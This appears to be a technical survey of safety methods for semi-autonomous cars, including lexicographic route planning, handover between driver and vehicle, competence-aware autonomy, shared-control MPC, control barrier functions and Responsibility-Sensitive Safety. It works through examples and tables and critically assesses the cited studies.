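Miura and colleagues tested exact planning on three kinds of problem, all in simulation. In RaceTrack, a car on a grid can change its speed by at most one unit in each direction at every step. The number of steps to the finish line ranks first, changes of velocity second and entering unsafe locations third. In SearchRescue, a vehicle crosses a grid to find one survivor and bring her to safety, with time ranked above fuel. The third problem is to plan both a route and when to turn on the engine, using maps of Amherst, Northampton and Holyoke in Massachusetts and synthetic data. Travel time ranks above energy use and engine switching.

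They first compared the quality of the plans with that of lexicographic value iteration. For this test, they set the local allowance η equal to the slack δ for the whole trip, although the 2015 formula would make η much smaller. On SearchRescue, a small change in η could make the objective values jump, while the exact method traded time against fuel more gradually. On one racetrack, the local method gave up no time for the lower objectives, but its results on those objectives were not much worse. On the other two tracks, both methods reached similar values, though the local method's fluctuated more. These tests did not produce a dramatic example of the "arbitrarily worse" cases that are possible in theory.

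The order of the costs in RaceTrack may suit a benchmark, but it would be strange for a real vehicle because the planner avoids unsafe locations only among plans that are already fast and smooth enough. Miura and colleagues point out that increasing the slack on the first cost can also tighten the limit that applies when the planner reaches the third.

Giving the car more time can make its trip more dangerous. Suppose the planner must choose between two plans, with a slack of one on velocity changes. Plan P takes 20 steps, changes velocity five times and never enters an unsafe location. Plan Q takes 21 steps, changes velocity twice and enters three unsafe locations. With no slack on time, only P qualifies. With one step of slack on time, both plans qualify at first, but Q's two velocity changes plus the slack of one set a limit of three. P exceeds that limit, so the planner picks Q and the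 car drives through three unsafe locations.

The other question was how long exact planning takes. The linear program includes every state, even those no sensible plan would visit. Miura and colleagues replaced it with I-dual, a heuristic search method that Trevizan and colleagues had developed for constrained problems. I-dual begins at the starting state and adds only states that its current best plan reaches. It uses estimates of the remaining costs at the edge of the explored region, and if these estimates are never too high, the final policy is optimal.

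Two other variants solve the first stage with a standard search algorithm, LRTDP or LAO*, and reuse the resulting lower bounds as estimates in the later stages. The table gives planning times in seconds for the smallest and largest slacks on the three tracks, which Miura and colleagues call blank, sym and track1.

| Track | Slack | Linear program | I-dual | LRTDP, I-dual | LAO*, I-dual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
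| blank | 0.1 | 361.8 | 22.6 | 45.5 | 26.4 |
| blank | 5.0 | 883.5 | 18.5 | 50.1 | 26.1 |
| sym | 0.1 | 57.9 | 378.7 | 78.8 | 45.2 |
| sym | 5.0 | 246.8 | 144.6 | 74.3 | 55.2 |
| track1 | 0.1 | 54.2 | 160.0 | 65.7 | 53.0 |
| track1 | 5.0 | 159.3 | 59.6 | 20.9 | 17.7 |

On the blank track, every form of search was much faster than the full program and generated less than a tenth of the states. With the smallest slack on sym, plain I-dual took more than six times as long as the full program, because its estimates did little to guide the search. On track1, the search had to expand more than half of all states. I-dual solves a new linear program in each round, so it is faster only if the search can leave out most of the problem. Miura and colleagues write that both variants with reused bounds beat the full program on sym, but in their own figures the LRTDP variant was slower there at the smallest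 slack.

Search helped far more on SearchRescue than on the Amherst–Northampton route. On five-by-five SearchRescue grids, where some problems have nearly 90 million states, the full linear program solved none of the test cases within an hour and 2 GB of memory. The search methods solved 17 to 28 of the 30 cases in each setting and generated at most about 10,500 states on average. On the Amherst–Northampton route, with a slack of 1 on both time and energy, search cut the solving time from 195 s to between 67 and 83 s.

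### Ranking the probability of staying safe first

In *Multiobjective Optimal Control with Safety as a Priority*, Lesser and Abate (2018) rank the probability of staying safe above their controller's other objective. Miura and colleagues cite the work as an application to smart buildings. In one respect, a probability is a better first objective than average harm, because it refers to whole runs. If staying safe means never entering a forbidden state, a run that enters one briefly counts as a failure, however long it stays safe afterwards.

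*Bi-Objective Lexicographic Optimization in Markov Decision Processes with Related Objectives* (Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) gives an exact method for this kind of ranking, without slack. The planner first computes the highest achievable probability of staying safe from each state. It then deletes every action that would lower this probability and finds the best average reward among the remaining policies. The second objective counts only the runs that stay safe, so a policy cannot improve its score by collecting a large reward just before a crash.

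Busatto-Gaston and colleagues prove that when the objective is to stay safe, the reduced model contains exactly the safest policies. When the objective is to reach a target, it also contains some policies that fail. An action that leaves a robot where it is may preserve its chance of arriving later, but a robot that repeats the action for ever never arrives. The planner excludes the failing policies in the next stage by minimising the expected number of steps on the runs that do reach the target. Two calls to existing verification software solve either problem, in time that grows polynomially with the size of the model.

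They illustrate the method with a robot on a frozen lake that must reach a target without falling into a hole. When the robot tries to move right, it does so with probability 0.8 and slips up or down with probability 0.1 each. On one map, the verification program Storm returned a policy that had the best possible chance of success but took 345 steps on average. Another policy with the same chance took only 34. Away from the holes, many moves are equally safe, so even without slack the second objective can be used to choose among them.

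Routes rarely tie on safety, because nearly every choice of road slightly changes the probability of a crash. A planner without slack will therefore pick the safest route, however slow it is. "Safest" also only means safest among the available options. *Lexicographic Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists as an advantage that the designer need not know in advance what level of safety is attainable. But as with tired driving, only a fixed limit would keep the car from setting off when even the safest policy is too dangerous.

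## How can control pass safely between driver and car?

In the route planners of 2015, the driver and the car can swap control at any intersection, instantly and without fail. A real driver who is reading a message needs time to look up, take in the road and grip the wheel, and may not react at all. If the car cannot drive itself on the next street, nobody can control it safely until the driver is ready.

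Zilberstein gives several reasons why a machine may need a person. The person may understand a situation better, perform actions that the machine cannot, or perform the same actions more skilfully, for example by removing a stuck light bulb without breaking it. For cars, the difficulty was perception. In a 2012 talk, Sebastian Thrun, who led the early stages of Google's self-driving project, said that sensing was not yet reliable enough for cases such as a plastic bag blowing in front of the car or a police officer signalling traffic to stop. The law can also require a person, and when Zilberstein wrote, California required a test driver, a steering wheel and brake pedals.

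The designer has to decide whether the planner's model includes that person. Zilberstein calls a system type I if it plans as though it were alone. A type I robot vacuum cleaner cannot plan on being carried upstairs, so it cannot work out whether it can reach the upper floor. A type II system includes human actions, and the uncertainty about them, in its plan. A type II vacuum cleaner may only need to text its owner and wait. A driver is much harder to model, because the time drivers need to switch attention depends on how tired they are and what they were doing.

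Zilberstein calls a state live if the system can still reach its goal, with human help if necessary, and a dead end if it cannot. A Mars rover waiting in safe mode is in a live state, but one with a flat battery it can no longer charge is in a dead end. A strong system is a type II system that always keeps itself safe, provided that people eventually act. It may have to override a human action that leads to a dead end, or idle to give the person more time. Zilberstein proposed ranking cost below staying in a live state, and hypothesized that a fairly small plan could often cover everything that matters for safety, even if it left the rest of the route unfinished.

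### Who can act in each state

In *Hierarchical Approach to Transfer of Control in Semi-Autonomous Systems*, Wray, Pineda and Zilberstein (2016) turned this account into a planning model. Each state records the situation and the actor in control, and each action specifies a road and the actor who should be in control next. A function ψ lists the actors able to control the vehicle in each situation. It always includes the driver, but includes the car only where the car can drive itself, such as on well-mapped roads.

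In this model, a state is live if the actor in control is on the list. In Zilberstein's definition, a state is live if the goal can still be reached from it. Two rules connect the definitions. Every goal state must be live, and no path may lead from a state that is not live to one that is. So if the car is in control where it cannot drive, the trip can no longer reach its goal.

A policy is strong if, starting from any live state, it never enters a state that is not live, regardless of chance. This condition covers every possible run, whereas slack limits an average. In his thesis, Wray adds the term "conditionally strong" for policies that meet the condition from only some starting states, and calls the remaining policies weak. A system is strong if at least one of its optimal policies is strong.

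Travel time is the only cost in the driving version, so the planner does not rank safety against other objectives. It solves a stochastic shortest-path problem in which any risk of entering a dead end makes the expected cost infinite. As long as a safe policy exists, the planner therefore rejects any policy with such a risk, however much time it would save.

### A second planner for the handover

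Route planning spans minutes or hours, while a handover takes seconds. A single model covering both in full detail would have 387 times as many states, or about 76,000 for Pittsburgh, the smallest map in Wray's tests. Wray and colleagues therefore use two planners. The upper one chooses roads and decides where control should pass between driver and car. The lower one carries out the handover, and the upper one requires only the probability of each outcome.

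The lower planner is a POMDP with one-second steps. Its state consists of the time left, the driver's condition, the last message to the driver and the time since that message. As in the route-planning POMDP of 2015, the planner must infer the driver's condition from noisy readings. At each step it can send a message, wait or abort. Each message has its own cost, because a continuous alarm is more effective than a blinking light but annoys people more. The handover succeeds if the driver takes control, aborts if the car pulls over, and fails if time runs out before either happens.

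To estimate the probability of each outcome, the designer solves the lower model in advance and simulates many handovers under its policy. If the driver takes over in 90 of 100 simulations and the car pulls over in the other 10, the upper planner uses probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1.

### The driver does not answer

Suppose the car is driving itself along a main road at 30 mph. In 20 seconds it will reach a junction where the only roads onward are side streets, on which it cannot drive itself. The driver is reading. The upper planner has chosen to take the main road to the junction and have the driver in control on arrival, so the lower planner starts with 20 seconds to transfer control.

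At first it assigns equal probability to every condition of the driver. The eye tracker's readings soon make "distracted" the most probable condition. The car flashes a light, then sounds a chime, then an alarm, and the driver keeps reading. When the clock reaches zero, the lower planner aborts. The upper planner now has a new actor in control, which represents a car parked safely at the roadside. That actor is on every list, so the state is live. The car can then prompt the driver again, as often as necessary.

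If the car did not abort, it would still be in control at the junction. Any road it then took would lead to an artificial "failure" location that it could never leave.

Wray proves that this never happens under the lower planner's optimal policy. At the deadline, aborting has zero cost and always works. Every other action has a positive cost and may fail, which brings a large penalty at each later step. Aborting is therefore the best choice, however likely the driver is to respond. Wray then shows that the destination can still be reached from every live state. The driver can get there because the road network is connected, a parked car can get there because each new request has some chance of success, and a car in control can hand over or park first. So the vehicle is a strong system.

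The proof depends little on the model of the driver. Suppose the model gives a distracted driver a 0.2 chance of taking over in each second after the alarm sounds. It then predicts that the driver will fail to take over within ten seconds in 11 per cent of cases. If the true chance is 0.1, the figure is 35 per cent. The car then has to pull over about three times as often as predicted, but by the theorem it remains safe. A rule to stop whenever nobody has taken over by the deadline would give the same protection without estimating the driver's condition.

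Under the costs printed in the thesis, the best plan for the lower planner is to wait without alerting the driver and then pull over at the deadline. Every message adds a cost, waiting adds almost none, and pulling over is as good as a successful handover. The program presumably also assigned a cost to stopping, since its simulated trips had to end with the driver in control, and they did.

### What has to be true on the road

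The theorem depends on Wray and colleagues' assumption that the car can always abort a handover safely. Their formulas give the abort a probability of 1 and a duration of zero. But a car travelling at 30 mph needs about 4.5 seconds and 30 metres to stop if it brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared. It also needs somewhere safe to stop, and there may be nowhere in a tunnel or on a narrow bridge. A designer could set the deadline a few seconds earlier, but would then have to show that the car can find a safe place in that time.

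The model also requires the car to detect with certainty whether the driver has taken over, because it treats only the driver's condition as uncertain. But a sensor may detect a hand on the wheel while the driver is still looking at a phone.

Finally, a driver who takes control must be able to drive. The lists of able actors depend on the place and not on the driver's condition, so the model counts a state as live even if the person at the wheel is asleep. The lexicographic planners of 2015 were designed to keep a tired person from steering, but this model always treats that person as able to drive safely. Zilberstein had cited research by Muttart and Fisher, who found that drivers do not slow down enough for a bend if they fail to scan it about five to eight seconds before reaching it. The model counts a handover as successful even if the driver takes the wheel one second before such a bend.

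### Ten cities, but no drivers

Wray and colleagues tested the model on road data from ten American cities. For each city, Wray's thesis reports 100 simulated trials between a start and destination far apart, with self-driving preferred on roads with a speed limit of at least 30 mph. He compared a driver who never used the automation, a car without a driver, and a driver and car sharing control. The last column gives the time the car drove itself as a share of the time it could have.

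| City | Driver alone (s) | Car alone (s) | Team (s) | Car's share in the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | 128 | did not arrive | 128 | 13% |
| Baltimore | 146 | 232 | 154 | 46% |
| Boston | 136 | did not arrive | 140 | 95% |
| Chicago | 99 | did not arrive | 142 | 85% |
| Denver | 128 | did not arrive | 132 | 81% |
| Los Angeles | 120 | did not arrive | 120 | 42% |
| New York | 294 | did not arrive | 313 | 54% |
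| Pittsburgh | 81 | did not arrive | 89 | 8% |
| San Francisco | 151 | 183 | 174 | 80% |
| Seattle | 111 | 138 | 111 | 0% |

The driver and car together always arrived, while the car alone could reach only three of the ten destinations. The car drove itself for large portions of the route in Boston, but hardly at all in Pittsburgh and never in Seattle, so Wray's statement that the team drives autonomously for large portions of the route does not hold for every city.

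A planner that minimised only expected travel time should never do worse than the driver alone, because the driver can keep control throughout. Yet in Chicago the team took 43 per cent longer. The likely cause is the preference for self-driving. The thesis describes this preference as a way of breaking ties between equally fast options, but in practice it seems to have outweighed some differences in time. Wray does not state how much travel time the planner could add to allow more self-driving.

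Wray and colleagues also connected the handover planner to a driving simulator with a real car and three large projectors. A photograph shows the system asking a person who is reading to take over. This was a demonstration, and they left experiments with people to future work. The trials therefore show that the planner can use a driver who behaves as the model assumes, but not how quickly people respond.

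### Drivers in partly automated cars

Cars now on sale test some of these assumptions, though not the whole model. A partially automated car controls its speed and steering, but the driver has to supervise it constantly and take over without a countdown. In March 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published its first ratings of the safeguards in such systems. It tested 14 systems from nine manufacturers and rated one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor, according to CollisionWeek's *IIHS Says First Partial Driving Automation Ratings Show Vehicle Manufacturers Have Work* (2024).

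Alexandra Mueller, who led development of the ratings, says in IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* that many vehicles do not adequately monitor whether the driver is looking at the road or is prepared to take control. Many also lack reminders that are early or forceful enough. A handover planner in such a car would have poor information about the driver and weak reminders to send. The ratings assess safeguards, not crashes, so they do not show how often drivers fail to take over.

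Mueller also led a study of how drivers respond to attention reminders. In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, she concludes that reminders that escalate and use several senses are very effective at changing behaviour, which supports moving from a light to an alarm. But the drivers also learned how the reminders worked, and the longer they used the system, the sooner they took their hands off the wheel again after an alert stopped. The 2016 model uses fixed response probabilities, so values measured in a driver's first week with the car could be inaccurate a few months later.

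The assumption that the driver can always drive is even weaker. Distraction and drowsiness contributed to almost 4,000 road deaths in the United States in 2023, and IIHS's *Subaru owners see value in driver attention system* describes that figure as almost certainly an undercount. These deaths show that having a person at the wheel is not enough to make a state safe, though they are little evidence about handovers because most driving still involves no automation.

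In studies of crash records for BMW and Nissan vehicles, IIHS and its sister organisation HLDI found that partial automation added no safety benefit beyond that of features such as automatic emergency braking. Auto Dealer Today's *Partial Automation Doesn't Add to Safety* reports that the vehicles were five to 11 years old and that IIHS accepts newer systems could be more effective. The findings also do not show that partial automation is harmful, and a comparison of crashes cannot isolate the seconds in which control changes hands. Still, they do not support the assumption behind the 2015 planners that a tired driver is safer when the car does more of the driving. The 2016 planner does not rely on that assumption. It favours self-driving on main roads because Wray assumes that drivers find those roads boring and prefer the car to drive there.

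One way to keep drivers ready is to let them steer a little without switching the automation off. Drivers whose cars allow this were 40 to 48 per cent less likely than others to say they would keep their hands off the wheel, according to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*. These figures are based on what drivers said, not on observed behaviour.

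### Learning how much autonomy to use

The function ψ is fixed before the trip, and either an actor can drive in a place or it can't. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, replace this with several levels of autonomy and let the system learn which one suits each situation. Their main example has four:

- with no autonomy, a person performs the action;
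- with verified autonomy, the system asks for approval before it acts;
- with supervised autonomy, it acts while a person watches and can override it;
- with unsupervised autonomy, it acts without anyone watching.

A policy now chooses an action and a level for each state. The planner predicts the result from its own chances of success and people's past responses. For instance, a refusal at the verified level leaves the system where it is, while an override at the supervised level takes it wherever the person chooses.

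Suppose, in an invented example, that crossing a certain junction by hand takes the driver six units of effort, approving the car's plan takes three, and supervising it takes one, plus six more after an override. If the driver always approves and overrides a fraction *p* of supervised crossings, supervision takes 1 + 6*p* units on average, which is less than the three units for approval if *p* is below one third. The car starts without a value for *p* and estimates it from the driver's responses.

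An autonomy profile lists the levels of autonomy that the system may use for each action in each state, and the planner treats this profile as a hard constraint. Among the policies that satisfy it, the planner minimises an overall cost that includes human effort. In the simplest version this cost is a weighted sum, so the designer again has to decide how much effort a minute of travel is worth.

The profile can change, but only with a person's consent. When a forbidden level next to the current one looks better, the system must ask permission before trying it. Basich and colleagues call this gated exploration. They recommend a strict initial profile where failure would have serious consequences and a looser one elsewhere. If the profile is too strict, the system may never find the best policy, but with no restrictions it may act unsafely while it learns.

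Basich and colleagues define a system's true competence as the highest level of autonomy it can handle without human overrides. They analyze theoretically whether the system converges on that level as feedback accumulates. Convergence doesn't limit the mistakes made along the way, so until the system's estimates are good, safety depends on the profile and on the person who grants permission. They also ran experiments on robot delivery and autonomous driving, and integrated the method with a prototype vehicle.

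To keep the model simple, they leave out the handover and assume that a driver who has to take over does so without delay. Their learning method also needs an attentive driver, because it treats the absence of an override as a sign that the car is handling the situation. At the junction above, an attentive driver might override four crossings in ten. The estimated cost of supervision would then be 3.4 units, and the car would ask for approval first. A driver who has stopped watching might override only one in ten. The estimated cost would fall to 1.6, and the car would rely on the driver's supervision and cross without asking.

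## How do constraints keep a driver's commands within safe limits?

In shared control, the driver steers and works the pedals for the whole trip, so the system doesn't depend on the driver being ready at a particular moment, as a handover planner does. A computer checks each command before it reaches the wheels, leaving safe commands unchanged and altering unsafe ones. The car should therefore stay on the road even if the driver is drunk, distracted or mistaken.

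Engineers also use shared control for remote driving. The *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (2022) describes an arrangement in which an operator sends commands over a network, and the vehicle's controller executes those it assesses as safe and can override the others. Every shared-control method in the survey uses model predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly optimises a short future trajectory and carries out only its first step.

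For a car with a driver inside, the optimisation problem looks roughly like this:

minimise (planned command − driver's command)² + discomfort

subject to every predicted position and speed lying within a safe region.

The driver's wishes are part of the objective function and safety is a hard constraint, so following the driver more closely can't justify a plan that leaves the safe region. In effect, the controller ranks safety first and the driver's intent and comfort second. This ranking needs no slack, because all plans inside the region count as equally safe, and on an ordinary road they usually include the one the driver asked for.

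### Blending and switching

Anderson, Iagnemma and their colleagues published an early version in 2010. Schwarting, Alonso-Mora and colleagues (2017), in *Parallel Autonomy in Automated Vehicles*, describe the group's approach as MPC that blends the driver's steering with the controller's according to how critical the planned trajectory is. A simple blend is

steering = *K* × controller's command + (1 − *K*) × driver's command,

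where *K* rises from 0 on an empty road to 1 in an emergency. Such a blend needs no model of the driver. According to *Active Safety System for Semi-Autonomous Teleoperated Vehicles* (2021), building a driver model takes actual driving tests, and the result is specific to one style of driving.

A blend of two safe commands can be unsafe. If a box lies in the middle of a wide road, the driver may steer right to pass it while the controller steers left by the same amount. At *K* = 0.5 the commands cancel out and the car drives straight into the box. To prevent this, the designer must make the controller steer the same way as the driver or make *K* reach 1 in time.

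Switching control between the driver and an automatic controller avoids the problem. *Optimal Planning and Control for Hazard Avoidance of Front-Wheel Steered Ground Vehicles*, a thesis that Iagnemma supervised, demonstrates this on a full-sized passenger car. The driver keeps control in benign situations, and the controller takes over in hazardous ones. To plan quickly enough, the method first works out avoidance manoeuvres for a single moving point, then uses their cost to guide the optimisation of a more detailed vehicle model.

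Constraint-based blending was also tested with twenty drivers, who remotely steered an unmanned ground vehicle through an outdoor obstacle course in a total of 1,200 runs. With the controller's help, they drove 26 per cent faster and had fewer collisions. The course had no traffic, but the trial is still stronger evidence than the route and handover planners had, because it did not rely on assumptions about how drivers would behave.

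### Two envelopes around the car

Erlien, Fujita and Gerdes (2016) defined the safe region with two envelopes. One contains the motions in which the car stays stable, and the other contains the positions free of obstacles. The driver has full control unless the controller predicts that the car will leave either envelope. *Safe Driving Envelopes for Path Tracking in Autonomous Vehicles* (Brown, Funke and colleagues, 2016) uses the same two envelopes.

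The stability envelope limits how the car slides and turns. *A phase portrait approach to vehicle stabilization and envelope control*, an earlier Stanford thesis, sets one boundary at the slip angle beyond which the rear tyres cannot produce more sideways force. Another boundary limits how fast the car rotates about its vertical axis. As the car nears that limit, the controller restricts the driver's steering angle to the largest stable value. The thesis tested the method on P1, a steer-by-wire car. A computer turns P1's front wheels and can change the driver's command because no mechanical link connects them to the steering wheel. The controller had to intervene to stabilise the car in several manoeuvres.

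The stability and collision-avoidance envelopes can conflict. The only way around an obstacle may be a swerve sharp enough to make the tyres slide. Erlien, Funke and Gerdes (2014) reported this conflict in simulations of aggressive manoeuvres. Giving both limits priority over the driver's wishes does not determine which limit should be relaxed.

*Creating Predictive Haptic Feedback For Obstacle Avoidance Using a Model Predictive Control* (Balachandran, Brown and colleagues, 2015) points out that a controller that intervenes early can steer more smoothly but interferes more with the driver. With steer-by-wire, the front wheels may also turn left while the driver is still holding the steering wheel to the right. *The Virtual Wheel Concept for Supportive Steering Feedback During Active Steering Interventions* (Balachandran, 2014) studied what torque the driver should feel in the steering wheel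 during large interventions, using Erlien and colleagues' obstacle-avoidance controller to produce them in simulation and in experiments.

### Intervening as little as possible

Erlien and colleagues controlled only the steering and assumed constant speed. A car that enters a bend too fast may also need to brake, and Schwarting and colleagues' controller can both steer and brake. Its cost function has one term for deviating from the driver's steering and acceleration, and another for the quality of the trajectory, which includes smoothness, progress and staying near the middle of the lane.

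The controller can measure only what the driver is doing now. Schwarting and colleagues therefore give the driver's term most of the weight at the start of the plan and reduce it to a tenth after half a second. After that, the plan mostly follows the lane. Within the hard constraints, the method optimizes a weighted sum, and one of its terms nudges even a safe driver towards the middle of the lane.

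The constraints keep the car within the road boundaries and outside an ellipse around each of the other vehicles. The ellipses are larger at later steps of the plan because predictions get worse with time. Schwarting and colleagues say that this keeps the probability of a collision below a chosen threshold. But their formula puts the edge of each ellipse at a fixed probability density, which isn't the same as a collision probability. It also treats each time step separately, so the total risk over a 50-step plan can be higher than the threshold.

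In every test, a person drove a simulated car with a real steering wheel and pedals. In one, an aggressive driver tried to accelerate into cross traffic while turning left. The controller stopped the car and let the driver merge when a large enough gap appeared. When a calm driver waited at the intersection longer than necessary, the controller let the car stand there, although its objective rewarded progress. It rarely changed the calm driver's commands, but it corrected insufficient braking and a missed counter-steer.

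There were no collisions in 50 random simulated left-turn scenarios with deliberately unsafe inputs, although the true collision rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Solving the problem took at most about 65 milliseconds on a laptop processor, fast enough to replan ten times a second. The simulation supplied the positions of the other vehicles, which a real car would have to measure. Schwarting and colleagues left tests on a real vehicle to future work.

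### When a valid plan leads to a dead end

An MPC controller can meet every constraint in its plan and still let the car reach a point where it can't stop in time. Suppose a car is travelling at 25 m/s towards a stationary queue, can brake at 5 m/s², and has a controller that plans two seconds ahead. The car needs 62.5 m to stop. When the queue is 60 m away, a plan to hold the current speed covers only 50 m and breaks no constraint, but braking can no longer prevent a crash.

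A controller has recursive feasibility if, whenever it can meet the constraints now, it can still meet them at every later step. Designers usually obtain this property with a terminal constraint, which requires each plan to end in a state where the car can stay safe, for example stopped clear of traffic. After the car carries out the first step of a plan that ends this way, it can complete the remaining steps and then stay stopped, so the controller always has a valid plan even if it finds no better one.

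The argument depends on the world behaving as predicted. If a pedestrian steps out or the road turns icy, the old plan may no longer be valid. Schwarting and colleagues list no terminal constraint. Their plans cover nearly nine seconds, which is long enough to stop from 25 m/s at a gentle 3 m/s². That makes the vehicle less likely to reach a state with no feasible plan, but it does not prove recursive feasibility.

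### A filter on the current command

A control barrier function enforces a limit without planning a trajectory. The designer chooses a quantity *h* that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge, and restricts how fast *h* may fall. Some earlier methods did not let *h* fall at all. A car with 100 m of room to spare could then never use any of it. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, let *h* fall quickly when it is large and ever more slowly as it approaches zero. A simple version of the condition is

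d*h*/d*t* ≥ −0.5*h*.

Under this condition, *h* shrinks no faster than *h*(0)e^(−0.5*t*), which never reaches zero, so a car that starts inside the safe region stays there.

Ames and colleagues apply the idea to adaptive cruise control. They use the rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be at least half the speed in kilometres per hour, or 1.8 times the speed in metres per second. This gives

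*h* = gap − 1.8 × speed.

Suppose the gap is 50 m, the car is travelling at 25 m/s and the car in front is travelling at a steady 20 m/s. Then *h* is 50 − 45 = 5 m, so it may fall no faster than 2.5 m/s. The gap is closing at 5 m/s, but braking at *b* m/s² raises *h* by 1.8*b* each second because a slower car needs less room. The condition becomes −5 + 1.8*b* ≥ −2.5, so the car must brake at 1.39 m/s² or more, whatever the driver commands. If the driver is already braking at 2 m/s², the filter leaves the command unchanged.

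The coefficient 0.5 is a design choice. A larger coefficient lets the driver get closer to the limit before the filter intervenes. With a coefficient of 1, for example, the driver could hold 25 m/s for the moment without violating the condition.

A filter changes the command as little as needed to satisfy the condition. Because the condition is linear in the command, this is a quadratic program, which minimises a quadratic function under linear constraints and can be solved very quickly by a computer. *Safety-Critical Traffic Control by Connected Automated Vehicles* (2023) uses such a filter to adjust the commands of an automatic controller that steadies the flow of traffic but is not necessarily safe. In a shared car, the filter would adjust the driver's commands instead.

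Ames and colleagues' cruise controller treats the gap to the car ahead as a hard constraint and the set speed as a soft one. A violation variable in the speed objective lets the car fall short of its set speed, with a penalty. In a simulation, the car started at 18 m/s, 150 m behind a car travelling at 10 m/s, with a set speed of 22 m/s. It reached the set speed while the gap allowed it, then slowed to follow the car ahead. It kept the gap rule throughout but exceeded typical limits for comfortable acceleration, because nothing limited the force at the wheels.

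### What ice does to the proof

The car may be unable to brake hard enough to satisfy the condition. If ice limits the braking of the car in the example to 1 m/s², *h* falls at 5 − 1.8 = 3.2 m/s even with full braking, but the condition allows only 2.5 m/s. No command satisfies the condition, so the quadratic program has no solution.

The car can break the rule without crashing. If it brakes as hard as it can and the car in front keeps its speed, *h* drops to −0.12 m after 3.2 seconds. The car is then briefly 12 cm closer than the rule allows, but still 39 m from the car in front. If the car in front also braked, the shortfall could be much larger.

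Ames and colleagues propose to solve this by including the braking limit in *h*. This shrinks the safe region to states from which the car can always keep the required gap using only the braking available. In the icy example, with the car in front at constant speed, the gap must be at least 50.12 m rather than 45 m. The car has to start braking earlier, and the designer has to know in advance how slippery the road can be.

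The smaller region is constructed so that the program has a solution everywhere in it, which serves the same purpose for the filter as recursive feasibility does for MPC. Ames and colleagues first assumed that the car in front kept a constant speed, then extended the problem to let it speed up and brake within known bounds. They acknowledge that when wheel force is limited, they cannot yet guarantee that the command changes smoothly enough for all of their theory to apply.

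Another remedy is to soften the gap rule. The controller may then fall short of the condition by an amount ε, with a penalty of *p*ε², where *p* is a weight, so the optimization problem always has a solution, even on ice. In *Representing the Unknown*, Nolte, Ernst and colleagues (2018) write soft constraints in this general form, each with its own weight. They cite work that treats collision avoidance as a hard constraint and traffic rules as soft ones.

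But with the softened rule, the car can also brake too little on a dry road, where it could have met the original condition. Suppose the driver wants to hold 25 m/s and the controller minimises *b*² + *p*ε². Meeting the condition requires braking at 1.39 m/s². The controller brakes at 1.06 m/s² with *p* = 1 and at 1.35 m/s² with *p* = 10. Even with *p* = 100, it brakes very slightly less than required. The driver's wish and the safety rule are now terms in one weighted sum, and the proof that *h* stays positive no longer holds.

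### On the test track

Ames and colleagues reported simulations, but several groups have since tried such controllers in full-sized cars. Voros, Li and colleagues (2025) had a driver deliberately steer out of the lane on a test track. Their filter intervened just enough to keep the car in its lane, and did not change the steering when there was no danger. They contrast this with several MPC methods that alter the driver's steering even when there is no danger, as Schwarting and colleagues' lane-centring nudge does.

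Their study does not cover how the car would detect what the driver intends. If a driver leaves the lane to avoid a child, the filter will oppose the manoeuvre unless another part of the car detects the driver's intention and switches the lane limit off. The experiments show that the filter can hold a real car inside a chosen boundary, but this is useful only when the boundary is in the right place.

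Other tests concern the stability limit. Electronic stability control, now common in cars, keeps the vehicle within the small range of motions that are stable without corrective steering. Dallas, Talbot and colleagues (2025) allowed a larger region of states from which some command can still keep the car from spinning. They defined an ellipse inside this region, based on how far the car slides sideways and how fast it rotates, and applied a barrier condition at its edge. On a closed course, an experimental vehicle under shared control drifted, sliding at the limit of its grip, and stayed inside the safe range.

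The Toyota Research Institute had tested an MPC controller for the same purpose a year earlier. In *Safe Stability Envelopes and Shared Control for Active Vehicle Safety* (2024), the controller matches the driver's inputs unless they would make the car spin or leave the track. A barrier filter needs much less computation than MPC because it checks only the current command. Both experiments put real tyres and actuators under extreme loads, but neither course had traffic.

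### A following distance with a proof

The gap rule in the cruise-control example is a convention and doesn't ensure that the car can stop if the one in front brakes suddenly. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) instead derives the gap from a worst case. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed RSS at the driving-technology company Mobileye and presented it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017).

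The car in front brakes as hard as the model allows. The car behind takes a response time ρ to react and may even accelerate during it, then brakes at a modest guaranteed rate. The minimum distance is how far the rear car travels before it stops, minus how far the front car travels:

*d* = *v*ᵣρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*ᵣ + ρ*a*)² / (2*b*ᵣ) − *v*_f² / (2*b*_f).

Here *v*ᵣ and *v*_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, *a* is the rear car's maximum acceleration, *b*ᵣ is its guaranteed braking, and *b*_f is the hardest braking assumed for the front car. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

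Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s. The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a 1 s response time and then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². During the response time, the rear car covers 20 + 1 = 21 m and reaches 22 m/s. It then needs 60.5 m to stop, while the front car needs 25 m. The minimum distance is 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 m, compared with 36 m under the 1.8-second rule. If the rear car could also guarantee braking at 8 m/s², the distance would fall to about 26 m.

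When the rear car is closer than the minimum distance, the situation counts as dangerous and the car must make a "proper response." During the response time it may accelerate at no more than *a*, and after that it must brake at *b*ᵣ or harder until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that follows this rule never hits the one in front. If the distance is safe, the car either stays safe or enters a dangerous situation with exactly enough room for the proper response. That response ends without a collision, and the same argument then applies again.

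When several cars are nearby, the planner calculates a limit on its own car's acceleration for each one and applies the lowest. The limits can't conflict, because braking harder satisfies them all. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose the rules to avoid such conflicts. If a car also had to speed up whenever another approached fast from behind, it might have to brake and accelerate at the same time. As with the other methods, the planner can optimize for comfort and speed within these limits.

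### What RSS assumes of other drivers

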